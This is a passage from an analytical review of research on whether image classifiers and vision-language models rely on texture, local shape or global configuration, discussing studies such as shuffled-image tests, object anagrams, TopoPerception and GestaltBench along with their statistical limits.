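| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | – |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | No |
| MobileNetV3 | 76.1% | 79.5% | 21.7% | No |
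| EfficientNet | 89.2% | 87.0% | 24.0% | No |
| EfficientNetV2 | 89.7% | 92.6% | 42.3% | No |
| ConvMixer | 81.5% | 92.0% | 43.7% | Yes |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | Yes |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% | Yes |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | Yes |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% under the coarse shuffle, but only 28% under the fine one. People kept 76% under the fine shuffle, and the two newer convolutional networks that the paper highlights kept 62% and 65%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape, though modern training can greatly reduce this reliance.

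In the 6×6 column, a network that goes from 28% to 62% has become less dependent on how the squares fit together, so its resemblance to people there is not evidence of global integration. The human figure shows that people can often name an object from its pieces when there are only 16 possible answers. It does not mean that they ignore layout.

A low score on shuffled images does not show global integration either. Under the 6×6 shuffle, the squares are about 37 pixels wide, and only about one in 40 33-pixel windows lies wholly inside a square. Seams would therefore break up most of a BagNet's evidence, even though a BagNet ignores layout beyond its window. Under the 3×3 shuffle, a little over 40% of these windows lie wholly inside a square. The ResNet-50 results therefore fit a network whose useful features are mostly smaller than a third of the image's width and often larger than a sixth.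 This supports the claim about local shape, but it also means that both sides of the dispute describe a largely local solution.

### How well the conclusion holds up

The comparison between texture and shape is uneven because, by the paper's measurements, the bilateral filter leaves about 52% of an image's texture, while the 6×6 shuffle leaves about 18% of its shape. A network that relied equally on both cues would therefore lose more accuracy under the shuffle. The result is still evidence against a very strong dependence on texture, but it cannot show that local shape matters three or four times as much as texture.

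The choice of photographs also makes the networks look more robust. Burgert and colleagues mostly used images that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. Such images probably contain several sufficient cues, so losing one does little harm. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet categories, average retained accuracy was 62% with texture smoothed and 24% under the 6×6 shuffle. The loss from smoothing was 38%, compared with 20% for the selected photographs, though the larger number of categories may explain part of the difference. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories. Zebras, spider's webs and stone walls were among the categories that depended unusually little on local shape.

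To measure the effect of the false edges that shuffling creates, the researchers copied the seams from a shuffled image onto the original as lines two pixels wide. With an 8×8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with the full shuffle, so the lines alone produced nearly half of the loss. The ResNet-50 with modern training scored 55% and 34%, so the lines produced well over half. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% and 35%, so the lines hardly affected it. The lines also interrupt some real contours, so they do not measure only the effect of the false edges. The seams do not explain the whole drop, as Burgert and colleagues correctly say, but they explain enough of it to make comparisons between networks doubtful.

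Training recipes raise a related problem, because CutMix creates sharp rectangular borders between unrelated pieces of images, so networks trained with it have already seen something like a shuffled image. Of the 12 networks, the four trained without CutMix kept at most 42% of their accuracy under the 6×6 shuffle, and the eight trained with it kept at least 44%. This is only a correlation, since the networks differ in many other ways and the researchers had to piece the recipes together from scattered documentation. They acknowledge that similarities between training techniques and suppression methods may affect the results. Training the same ResNet-50 with and without CutMix, leaving everything else unchanged, would test whether CutMix causes the difference.

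The gap between people and networks also depends on how answers are scored. The main analysis counts a network as correct only if it assigns the right category a probability above 50%. If the category it rates most likely is taken as its answer instead, the basic ResNet-50 rises from 28% to 36% under the 6×6 shuffle, and ConvNeXtV2 rises from 65% to 75%, almost the human figure.

Later work supports part of the conclusion. Kim and colleagues built a new test from ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Shape and texture appear in separate images. The score for each cue is the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is where the network ranks the right category among all its categories, so ranking it second scores 0.5. Texture made up 0.49 of a ResNet-50's combined score on this test, compared with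 a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The near-even split depends partly on which categories the researchers chose, but it makes a strong general texture bias hard to defend.

Training data seem to matter at least as much as the type of network. When Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on other kinds of images, it relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images, where a field or a housing estate often looks like a repeating pattern. For recent vision transformers, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that simple classifiers applied to the networks' inner layers could usually still separate an object from its background after its original textures were replaced with random ones. These models therefore contain shape information that doesn't depend on texture, but this does not show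 that they use it to name the object.

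## Object anagrams made from the same image pieces

The object anagrams of Doshi and colleagues test whether a model can use the arrangement of an object's parts to name it. In one example, the same sixteen squares form either a wolf or an elephant.

### How two animals share sixteen squares

The pictures come from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step. A network estimates which part of the current image is noise, given a text prompt that describes the wanted picture. Geng, Park and Owens (2023), in *Visual Anagrams*, found a way to make one image satisfy two prompts, and Doshi and colleagues adapted it. For a wolf and an elephant, each step works like this:

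1. The network estimates the noise in the current image, given the prompt for a wolf.
2. The program moves the sixteen squares into a second order, chosen at random beforehand, and the network estimates the noise again, this time given the prompt for an elephant.
3. The program moves the squares of the second estimate back to their original places, so that the two estimates line up.
4. It averages them, removes some of that noise and starts the next step.

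Every step pushes the same pixels towards a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. If *z* is the current image, Π the rearrangement, Π⁻¹ its reverse and *ε* the network's noise estimate, then the combined estimate is

½ [ *ε*(*z*, wolf) + Π⁻¹ *ε*(Π*z*, elephant) ].

Doshi and colleagues' printed formula differs from this in two places. It uses the first prompt in both estimates, and it adds the estimates without halving the sum. Followed literally, it would steer both arrangements toward a wolf and subtract roughly twice the noise present. Both differences are almost certainly errors in the text. The paper's description assigns the rearranged image to the second animal, and its example pairs show two different animals. The original method gives each view its own prompt and averages the estimates. The newer generator described in *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model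 for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (Gao and Jia, 2026) also uses two prompts.

The method works only for some transformations. A diffusion model is trained on pictures mixed with noise that is independent at every pixel, and it does badly on any other kind of noise. Geng and colleagues show that multiplying an image by a matrix *A* preserves this kind of noise exactly when *A* is orthogonal (*AA*ᵀ is the identity matrix). Moving pixels around meets this condition because shuffled independent noise is still independent, but blending neighbouring pixels, as ordinary software does when it rotates a picture by a few degrees, violates it.

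The nine categories are bear, rabbit, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. Every prompt described a painting with "simple black paint texture on a grey background", which keeps the pieces similar in style across animals. The finished picture is 256 pixels wide, so each piece is 64 pixels wide.

### Scores for 86 models

The *Configural Shape Score* (CSS) is the share of these pairs in which a model names both animals correctly. Most of the 86 models choose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so Doshi and colleagues grouped the relevant categories under the nine animals and used the group with the highest-scoring category as the model's answer. The tiger group also includes lions, leopards and cheetahs, so confusing one of these cats with another doesn't lower the score.

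The table lists the models for which the paper gives numerical scores. "B/16" means a base-sized vision transformer that divides each image into squares 16 pixels wide.

| Model | Main training data | ImageNet accuracy | CSS | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | Labelled photographs | 41.38% | 2.78% | 2 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel windows | Labelled photographs | 55.08% | 1.38% | 1 |
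| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | Labelled photographs | 61.28% | 5.5% | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | – | 16.67% | 12 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 76.35% | 23.61% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 74.96% | 77.78% | 56 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with captions | – | 77.78% | 56 |

ViT-B/16 and SigLIP have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but their scores on the anagrams differ by 54 points. This is the paper's clearest result, and it fits the BagNet finding that a model can do well on ImageNet whether or not it uses the layout of the image.

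The two models also differ in how they classify images. ViT-B/16 uses a classifier trained on ImageNet's categories, while SigLIP compares the image with written category names. This difference cannot explain the whole gap, because DINOv2 and EVA-CLIP also use ImageNet classifiers and score 61% and 78%. Training data are harder to rule out as an explanation, because the high-scoring models were trained on far larger and more varied collections of images.

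Doshi and colleagues attribute the effect to DINOv2's training objective. DINOv2 learns by matching its output for a small crop of an image to a second network's output for a larger crop, which rewards inferring the whole from a part. The paper reports that learning to fill in hidden pixels, which also requires no labels, does not produce the same effect on its own, so the absence of labels is an unlikely explanation. This comparison doesn't separate the influence of the objective from that of the training data. Separating them would require training the same network on the same images with each objective.

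Human participants saw each of the 144 images for three quarters of a second, followed by half a second of visual noise, and then chose one of nine icons. The paper plots the human score as a line on a graph but doesn't give the number in the text, and it describes the best models as approaching that score. So people did better than any model, but probably not by much. The experiment was small, and the newest model, SigLIP 2, dates from early 2025.

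### How much 72 pairs can show

The last column of the table shows the number of pairs out of 72. Every score in the paper is a multiple of 1/72, allowing for truncated decimals, and the human experiment used 72 pairs. Nine categories give 9 × 8 = 72 ordered pairs of different animals, so the set probably has one anagram for each pair.

If we treat the pairs as a random sample, the standard error of a score *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/72), or about 5 percentage points for both ViT-B/16 and SigLIP. Their 95% intervals run from about 15% to 35% and from 67% to 86%, respectively, so chance in the choice of pairs cannot explain the gap between them. It could easily explain smaller gaps, since two models that score around 50% would have to differ by about 16 points before we could tell them apart from their scores alone. Comparing the models pair by pair would be more sensitive.

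Doshi and colleagues later made 1,440 pairs, which reduces the standard error to about 1 point, and retested all 86 models. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99, which resolves most of the concern about sampling. Concerns about style and picture quality remain, because the new pairs came from the same generator and a correlation would not reveal a shift that affected every model equally.

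### Raising shape bias barely changes the score

Stylized, adversarial and sparse training are three methods known to raise shape bias. Adversarial training uses images with small changes chosen to fool the network, and sparse training keeps only the strongest responses in each layer. Doshi and colleagues found that all three raised shape bias a good deal but raised CSS little or not at all.

The evidence is strongest for adversarial training, where the comparison covered ten versions of ResNet-50 trained against increasingly strong attacks. Shape bias rose with attack strength, but CSS stayed flat. With 72 pairs, a comparison of two networks could miss a gain of several points, but a trend across ten would be harder to miss.

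Shape bias is not irrelevant, however. Across all the models, it correlated with CSS at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variance in the other. This comparison used a corrected form of shape bias. If *S* and *T* are the numbers of shape and texture answers and *N* is the number of images, the corrected score is

√(*S*/(*S* + *T*)) × √(*S*/*N*).

The second factor lowers the score of a network that rarely gives the shape answer, but it only partly removes the problem with the ratio. For the network described earlier, whose shape answers stayed the same while its texture answers fell from 600 to 50, the corrected score still rises from 20% to 37%. When Doshi and colleagues removed the conflicting texture from the background of the test images, the corrected score rose across the 86 models by about as much as stylized training had raised it, even though the networks had not changed.

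An earlier measure supports the same separation, using a network's internal responses instead of its answers. In *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) measured these responses to 3,925 ordinary photographs. Their index, which has a useful range of 0 to 1, is high if the response stays the same when a photograph is moved, turned or resized but changes when its pieces are scrambled.

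| Training | Network | Change in shape bias | Change in index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized | ResNet-50 | +0.600 | +0.008 |
| Adversarial | ResNet-50 | +0.511 | +0.08 |
| Sparse | Several sparse networks | +0.468 | −0.05 |

The two scales are not directly comparable. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 0.24 on the index, so a gain of 0.08 may be more meaningful than it looks. The result for stylized training is clear because the index hardly changed.

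### Where the pieces come together

Attention is the step in which a vision transformer updates its description of each input square using the others. DINOv2-B/14 cuts a 224-pixel image into a grid of 16 by 16 input squares, each 14 pixels wide and so much smaller than an anagram piece. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one layer at a time, in two ways:

- *Attend inside* lets each square use only squares within one or two steps of it, counted along rows and columns.
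- *Attend outside* lets it use only squares farther away than that.

The classifier bases its answer on a separate summary, which could still use information from every square. The researchers recorded how much this summary changed and how far CSS fell.

Limiting DINOv2's attention to squares within two squares of each other badly disrupted its summary in the middle layers, and did less damage in the early and late ones. Limiting attention to squares farther apart did almost no damage. In ViT-B/16, which has a low CSS, the short-range limit disrupted the summary less. Doshi and colleagues conclude that interactions beyond two squares are both necessary and sufficient for DINOv2's score, and that the middle layers do most of the integration.

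The conclusion about the middle layers seems sound, but the near and far conditions remove very different amounts of information. At most 13 of the 256 squares lie within two steps of any square, so limiting attention to that range removes about 95% of what a square could use, while limiting it to squares outside the range removes about 5%. A fairer control would let each square use 13 squares chosen at random from the whole image. If CSS stayed high, distance would be the likely cause of the damage. If it fell sharply, the cause might be the loss of so much information.

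"Long-range" also covers fairly short distances here. An anagram piece is between four and five input squares wide, so two squares more than two steps apart may belong to the same piece. The restriction blocks most communication between pieces, but also a good deal of the communication within each piece, which a model might need just to recognise an ear.

Testing one layer at a time can understate a layer's importance, because other layers may compensate. The researchers therefore also restricted attention in either all layers before a chosen point or all layers after it, in four sizes of DINOv2. The largest changes in the summary again came from the middle layers. *When Models See Wholes*, a follow-up by Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), reports that removing contextual influence in these layers makes CSS collapse. It also reports that in models with high scores, information about each square's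 position stays orderly until deeper in the network.

How a model encodes position seems to matter a lot. The ViT-B/16 that scored 23.61% learns a separate code for each location. Variants with rotary encoding, which makes the comparison of two squares depend on their offset from each other, scored between 48.61% and 52.77%. A variant with another relative encoding scored 38.89%. The rotary variants differ among themselves by only three pairs, which means nothing, but their lead over the standard model is 18 pairs or more. These are all models trained on labels, so low scores are not an inevitable result of labelled training. (If the variants' training recipes also differed, some of the gain may come from that.)

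### Comparing pictures by pieces and by animal

Attention tests do not work on convolutional networks, which have no attention to restrict. For these, Doshi and colleagues compared a network's internal responses to two pictures at a time, using 60 pairs of each of three kinds:

- the same pieces forming different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant;
- different pieces forming different animals;
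- different pieces forming the same animal, such as two wolves.

If a layer mainly registers the pieces, the first kind should look most alike to it. If it registers the animal, the third should.

In EVA-CLIP, pictures with the same pieces were the most similar in the early layers. Just past the midpoint, two wolves made from different pieces became more similar than a wolf and an elephant made from different pieces. By the final layers, two wolves were the most similar, and sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces remained the most similar throughout. The animal shown had only a slight effect, and only in the last layer.

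This agrees with the attention tests about where the change happens and extends the finding to a network with a different design. The correlations across models add less than their size suggests. In the last layer, CSS correlated at 0.80 with the advantage of same-animal pairs and at −0.70 with the influence of shared pieces. A network whose final responses group wolves with wolves will usually name wolves correctly, so the first correlation is close to what we should expect anyway. Among DINOv2 models, the correlations are 0.94 and −0.86, but they come from only eight closely related networks.

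### Reading the seams

The patterns that form where pieces meet are a possible local shortcut here. The generator makes both pictures look coherent, so a line across a seam in the wolf may form part of a muzzle, and the same pieces rearranged into the elephant may form part of a trunk.

BagNets are a natural control because they add up evidence from small windows and ignore where each window is in the image. The three BagNets named both animals in only 1, 2 and 4 of the 72 pairs. The one with 33-pixel windows could have used the seams, since about three quarters of its windows cross at least one. Doshi and colleagues conclude that details at the seams are not enough to identify both animals.

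For very small details, that is good evidence. The seams may carry a little information, since random guessing would get four or more pairs right only about 1% of the time, and a classifier that recognised only the pieces would score zero. Cropping might also contribute. The researchers trimmed the pictures from 256 to 224 pixels, which removes 23% of the area, all of it at the edges, so a piece at the edge of one picture and in the middle of the other is not quite the same in both.

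The BagNet result does not rule out reliance on details larger than its 33-pixel window, which is too small to contain even one whole piece. Four pieces that meet at a corner cover a quarter of the original picture and may show most of a head. A model that recognised heads could score well on CSS while ignoring the legs, the body and their relation to the head. Such a model would integrate information across a few pieces, which is more than BagNet can do but less than the phrase "holistic shape" suggests. Testing a BagNet with windows of about 130 pixels, or showing the high-scoring models only part of each picture, would reveal how much of the animal they need.

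The control is also valid only if BagNets can recognise this style of painting. If they fail on black-paint animals in general, their low scores are not evidence about seams.

### Unfamiliar paintings and missing single-image scores

The same doubt applies to ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They were trained on ImageNet photographs, while SigLIP and EVA-CLIP were trained on captioned web images, which include many paintings and drawings. Some of the difference in CSS may therefore come from familiarity with the style.

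Doshi and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that even models with poor scores can classify single anagram images successfully. The paper doesn't report single-image accuracy, but the joint score limits what it can be. ViT-B/16 gets both images right in 23.6% of pairs, so it must get between 23.6% and 61.8% of single images right. For SigLIP, the limits are 77.8% and 88.9%. ViT-B/16 must therefore be at least 16 points worse than SigLIP on single images too.

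Accuracy near 62%, the top of the range, would mean that the model still names one of the two animals correctly in almost every pair it fails, as expected if it can recognize the painted animals but usually ignores the arrangement. Accuracy near 24%, the bottom of the range, would mean that it usually misses both. The cause could be the style, or pieces that suggest a third animal when their arrangement is ignored.

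Two of the paper's other results suggest that style is not the main cause. Training on Stylized-ImageNet, which redraws photographs with the textures of paintings, hardly improved networks' scores. Those paintings were varied and often colourful, though, so this differs from training on black paint on grey. The rotary versions of ViT-B/16 scored twice as high as the standard one on the same pictures. An easy direct test would be to have the generator paint a single animal from each prompt, with no second animal to accommodate, and check whether the low-scoring models classify it correctly.

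Such pictures would also show how much the anagram method itself lowers scores. Gao and Jia point out that averaging two noise estimates dilutes both subjects and produces a compromise between their shapes. They also describe known failures in which one subject dominates the picture or the two occupy separate regions. A pair with a clear wolf and a vague elephant lowers every model's CSS, but probably lowers it most for models that already handle the style poorly.

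### Anagrams made by turning the whole picture

Other researchers have used anagrams that show a different object when the whole picture is rotated, such as a dog that becomes a boot. These have no seams, and every pixel keeps its neighbours. Their weakness is that rotation also turns every local detail, and people and networks may find an eye on its side harder to recognise than an upright one.

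Boger and Firestone, in *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, used six such pictures to study whether people's attention responds to the difference between living things and objects. In a search task, people found a target among six pictures 108 milliseconds faster when it was an animal among objects, or an object among animals, than when all the pictures were of one kind. Both kinds of set contained the same images in different orientations. In a memory task, people noticed a replaced picture more often when an animal replaced an object or an object replaced an animal, by 3.7 percentage points in one experiment and 4.7 in another.

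Later experiments tested other explanations and found no search advantage for written names or for filled-in outlines of the pictures, which keep their orientation and proportions but look like blobs. The journal *eLife* nonetheless warned in its first assessment of *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images* that arrangements of features at an intermediate scale might contribute to the effects. The outlines do not rule this out, because they contain no inner features. The final assessment, after eight experiments, called the evidence convincing. These results show that people respond to what the whole picture depicts even when that is irrelevant to the task. CSS does not measure whether models do the same.

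*(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 50 pictures that look like a duck in one orientation and a rabbit in another. The main tests used five LLaVA models from 2023 and 2024, all of which use CLIP's image encoder. Depending on the model, the favoured animal switched at some angle of rotation for 37 to 44 of the pictures. Another model had already screened the pictures for validity, so these numbers may be higher than for unscreened pictures.

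Near the switching angle, the most closely examined model gave only about 10% of the probability to answers that named more than one animal. It gave such answers at least 98% when the picture showed a duck and a rabbit side by side. The model could therefore name two animals, but it usually treated the ambiguous picture as showing only one.

However, the model can switch from duck to rabbit without weighing the whole figure. Adding a red circle near the beak in the classic duck-rabbit drawing moved the answer towards "duck", and adding one near the rabbit's mouth moved it towards "rabbit". The drawing itself stayed the same, so a small region may provide much of the evidence for each animal.

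## Shapes and hidden figures that show only as a whole

A few neighbouring pieces of an object anagram may be enough to identify the animal. Topology offers properties that can't be identified from a small part of a figure. This branch of mathematics studies what stays the same when a figure stretches or bends without tearing, such as how many separate pieces and holes it has, and which parts lie inside others.

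Even these properties can have local clues. An O has a hole and a C does not, but a patch that contains the C's gap is enough to tell them apart. The clue disappears only if both kinds of figure have many similar gaps.

### Figures built from random trees

*TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) generates figures of this kind from random spanning trees. The method starts with a square grid of *n* × *n* points. A spanning tree is a set of links between neighbouring points that joins all the points without forming a loop. The method picks one at random from all the possible trees. Each point becomes a block three pixels wide, and the image is 4*n* + 1 pixels wide.

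Removing any link from a tree splits it into two pieces, and adding any link closes a loop. On a grid of 7 × 7 points, a tree uses 48 of the 84 possible links, so the spot where a link is missing or extra looks like dozens of other spots in the image. This is an example of Minsky and Papert's result that connectedness is not local.

The grid size sets how fine the image's detail is. The easiest level has 7 points per side, giving an image 29 pixels wide, and each level after that adds two points per side. If a model effectively processes the image at a lower resolution, narrow gaps close or links vanish, which changes the topology. The level at which a model starts to fail should therefore indicate how much detail it keeps.

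Zhou and colleagues prefer this design to mazes like those of Lotfi and colleagues, where a model that finds a path can stop without examining the rest of the picture. They call their test free of shortcuts, which is true if they mean that no single patch gives the answer. But the local counts that Minsky and Papert used still add up to the number of pieces minus the number of holes. If the classes of image differ in that number, a network trained on them could learn to add up counts from small windows without tracing the figure.

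### Seven models and two guessing rates

The question and its five options are the same for every image. Options B, C and D describe the three topological classes in the test, and options A and E are never correct. Each level has 300 images, 100 per class.

A model that ignores the image is right on a third of its B, C and D answers and on none of its A and E answers. It scores 20% if it guesses evenly among all five options, and 33.3% if it avoids A and E, even if it always answers C. If it chooses A or E a share *q* of the time, its expected score is (1 − *q*)/3. The last column of this table uses that formula for the easiest level.

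| Model | Accuracy | A and E answers this implies, if the model ignores the image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.0% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.3% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 34% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 41% |
| o3 | 12.0% | 64% |

The models' answers don't seem to have depended on the image. Each model gave nearly the same spread of answers whichever class the image belonged to. Both Gemini models strongly favoured C, and o3 strongly favoured A.

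Zhou and colleagues also report that within each company's models, those with stronger reasoning scored lower, and suggest that reasoning in words may override a weak visual signal. The data don't support this. If the answers don't depend on the image, the ranking reflects only how often each model picks an option that is never right, and o3 comes last because it often picks A. Most of the gaps are also small for a test of 300 images. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 leads Claude Opus 4 by 5.7 points, with a standard error of about 3.6.

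A better test is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven models, using photographs of real-world illusions, such as a van with a grey convertible painted on its side. On yes-or-no questions about what was present, reasoning raised the accuracy of four models by 2.6 to 4.9 points and lowered that of the other three by 1.2 to 3.6 points. On open questions about what the picture showed, it helped all seven a little.

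Newer models show a similar pattern on the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam. Kelly and colleagues' strict score counts a question only if the model gets every variant right every time. They found that more reasoning effort raised this score by an average of 28.5 points on tasks with strict writing constraints, but by only 1.9 on counting objects in pictures. With more effort on the visual questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.9% to 55.7%, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen fell from 62.1% to 47.9%. Reasoning in words seems to help perception little on average, but there is no good evidence that it generally does harm.

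### Twelve kinds of hidden target

The random trees mean nothing, which makes them clean but unlike most pictures. *GestaltBench*, from November 2026, uses targets that people can name. It has 3,613 images, of which 800 are ordinary photographs of animals for comparison. The rest belong to twelve families in four groups, named after ideas from Gestalt psychology, which studies how people perceive parts as organised wholes:

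- *Reification* is supplying form that is missing. In one family, masks cover some of the strokes in a Chinese phrase, and the task is to read the phrase.
- *Emergence* is seeing a whole in scattered elements, such as a cow drawn entirely in typed characters.
- *Invariance* is recognising something after a transformation, such as a sentence in mirror writing.
- *Multistability* is the competition between two readings of one picture. In one image, white ornaments on a park bench also spell the word "Faith".

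The prompt explains how the picture works and names the type of target, such as an English word. The model gets credit only if its description includes the complete target. Eleven vision-language models averaged 18.68% over the twelve families, and the best, GLM-5V-Turbo, scored 29.69%. Seven people averaged 66.43% on a sample of the images. The models averaged 78.39% on the ordinary animal photographs.

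The other ten models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus, Llama 4 Maverick, LLaVA-NeXT-110B and Mistral Large 3. There were no Claude models and none of the newest models, such as those in the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 series.

| Group | Family | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reification | Chinese phrases with masked strokes | 28.6% | 78.1% | 62.9% |
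| | Chinese idioms fused into one character, easy | 0.2% | 1.0% | 62.9% |
| | The same, hard | 1.2% | 7.7% | 42.9% |
| Emergence | Animals in typed characters | 14.5% | 47.4% | 68.6% |
| | Animals in black and white patches | 76.6% | 88.2% | 71.4% |
| | Figures in coloured dots | 23.9% | 46.6% | 65.7% |
| | Phrases split between text and its shadow | 30.1% | 78.5% | 77.1% |
| Invariance | Mirror writing | 29.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% |
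| | Abstract portraits of famous people | 3.2% | 7.9% | 57.1% |
| Multistability | Words hidden in scenes | 4.6% | 8.4% | 82.9% |
| | Phrases hidden in scenes | 10.0% | 17.5% | 88.6% |
| | Animals hidden in scenes | 2.4% | 5.0% | 80.0% |

The best model beat the human average in four families, but no model reached 18% in six others. The leading model also varied by family. GLM-5V-Turbo led overall but recognised none of the animals in typed characters, while GPT-4o recognised 47%. These scores are hard to explain by a single general ability to integrate.

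Six models did better on the black and white patches than on the ordinary photographs, but the patches may show easier animals, because only 306 of the 800 converted photographs passed the screening. Some converted images may also keep an outline or a patch of stripes that a model could use as a local shortcut.

### Do the human and model scores compare like with like?

Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on knowledge of Chinese. Three families are entirely in Chinese and two are half in Chinese, which together make up a third of the overall average. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 could read mirror writing, since they read all 107 mirrored English sentences, but they read none of the 107 mirrored Chinese phrases. The portraits require knowing the person's face, and some models may decline to name real people as a matter of policy.

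However, these problems don't explain the overall gap. On the six families that need neither Chinese nor famous faces, the models average 22% and people average 76%, which is a wider gap than when all the families are included.

A more difficult objection is that the makers removed images that people could not recognise but did not do the same for models, which can by itself give people an advantage. But the largest gaps between people and models are in the hidden words and hidden phrases, where this screening removed almost nothing. The makers dropped only six of the 400 hidden-word images, all of them completely black, and none of the hidden phrases. Screening was strictest for the two sets of converted animal photographs, where about 60% of the candidates failed, and models beat people on one of those sets.

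Each family's human score comes from only 35 answers to ten images, so differences of ten points between families mean little. Two people and three models answered identical questions about one set of 60 images. The people averaged 66.67%, and the models scored between 18% and 30%. These results establish a large gap for those models, but not its exact size.

A low score can also mean that a model reported the wrong thing. The hidden animals come from six equally common kinds, so a model that answered "cat" every time would score about 17%, far above the actual average of 2.4%. Most responses evidently described the scene and offered no hidden animal. Naming the target does not seem to solve this. In a small trial of puzzles for telling people from programs, the task was to select every tile in a grid of nine that contained a given target. People solved 96% of the hidden-word puzzles, and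 three models solved none of them. (There were only four such puzzles, and one wrong tile was enough to fail.)

Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.5 recognised 0.9% of the animals in typed characters, compared with 44.6% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 may really be worse at this task, or the 1,024-token limit on each response may have cut some of its answers short if reasoning counted towards the limit. At its highest setting, GPT-5.5 used an average of about 2,300 reasoning tokens on the questions of Kelly and colleagues.

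### Why shrinking the picture helps

A model can fail to recognize a hidden figure because of a problem with resolution, encoding or integration. In a resolution problem, the image the model receives has too little detail. In an encoding problem, the image has enough detail, but the model's description of each small square loses information needed to recognize the figure. In an integration problem, the descriptions are good enough, but the model fails to combine them.

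For *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) made 112 pictures with hidden words or objects, using much the same kind of image generator as *GestaltBench* used for its hidden words. Eleven models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recognised between 0% and 5.4% of either type. Naming the hidden word or object and asking whether it was present raised the best score only to 10.7%. When the pictures were shrunk from 512–1,440 pixels to 32–128 pixels, the same models recognised 91% to 100%.

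Shrinking an image only removes pixels, so the failures on the full-size images cannot come from missing detail. The models also clearly knew the words and objects. The remaining possible causes are encoding and integration, and shrinking affects both.

A vision transformer that takes squares 14 pixels wide divides a picture 1,024 pixels wide into about 5,300 squares, and one 128 pixels wide into about 80. A letter that covered hundreds of squares in the large picture fits into a few in the small one, which makes the task much more like ordinary reading. If anything, shrinking the picture makes the task more local, so the high scores on small pictures are not evidence that the models can integrate over long distances.

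But shrinking also removes the leaves, bricks and faces of the visible scene. The models may have been able to combine the distant parts but responded to the more detailed scene instead, much as a classifier may rely on texture when it could use shape. Blurring the picture without shrinking it would help distinguish these explanations, because a blur removes the competing detail while leaving the letters spread over the same number of squares. Li and colleagues tested five models on one picture, using changes in brightness and contrast and an enhancement that included edge detection. Nearly all of these attempts failed, but none used a plain blur.

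They argue that redundancy obscures the hidden figure, having counted about 1,000 nearly identical descriptions of squares in large pictures and about 10 in small ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since a large picture has far more squares. For the sizes above, the counts are 19% of the squares in a large picture (1,000 out of 5,300) and 12% in a small one (10 out of 80).

Enlarging part of a picture can help too. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) examines 2,753 wrong answers by three families of open models that became right after a zoom. For each one, the researchers looked for the simplest remedy that worked, such as hiding the surroundings, encoding the same pixels more finely or supplying new pixels. The models needed a better encoding of existing pixels more often than they needed new pixels. Together with the shrinking result, this suggests that the models recognise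 a pattern best when it covers a moderate number of input squares, rather than a fraction of one or many hundreds.

Resolution matters for small objects in large pictures. According to *Know When to Zoom* (2026), newer Claude models shrink an image to at most 2,576 pixels on its long side. A car 20 pixels wide in a photograph 8,000 pixels wide would shrink to about 6 pixels. Cutting real photographs into up to nine tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 points for Claude and Gemini models. Shrinking cannot explain the failures on hidden words in *GestaltBench*, because those pictures are only 512 pixels wide.

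The random trees may have the opposite problem. Each image is only 29 pixels wide, so it fits into about four squares of 14 pixels unless the model enlarges it first. The description of each square would then have to preserve the exact links among a dozen points, so the models may have failed at encoding the squares, before they could integrate them. Enlarging the same trees without changing their layout would test this.

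### Where the strongest models stand

Humanity's First Exam includes the newest models. The five best scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the strict score (90.2% on the visual questions alone). On the same exam, GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in *GestaltBench*, scored 84.5% on single tries and 51.7% on the strict score. Part of that difference comes from selection, because GPT-5.5 was one of the models Kelly and colleagues used to find questions that models get wrong. Even so, the results for hidden figures are probably a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

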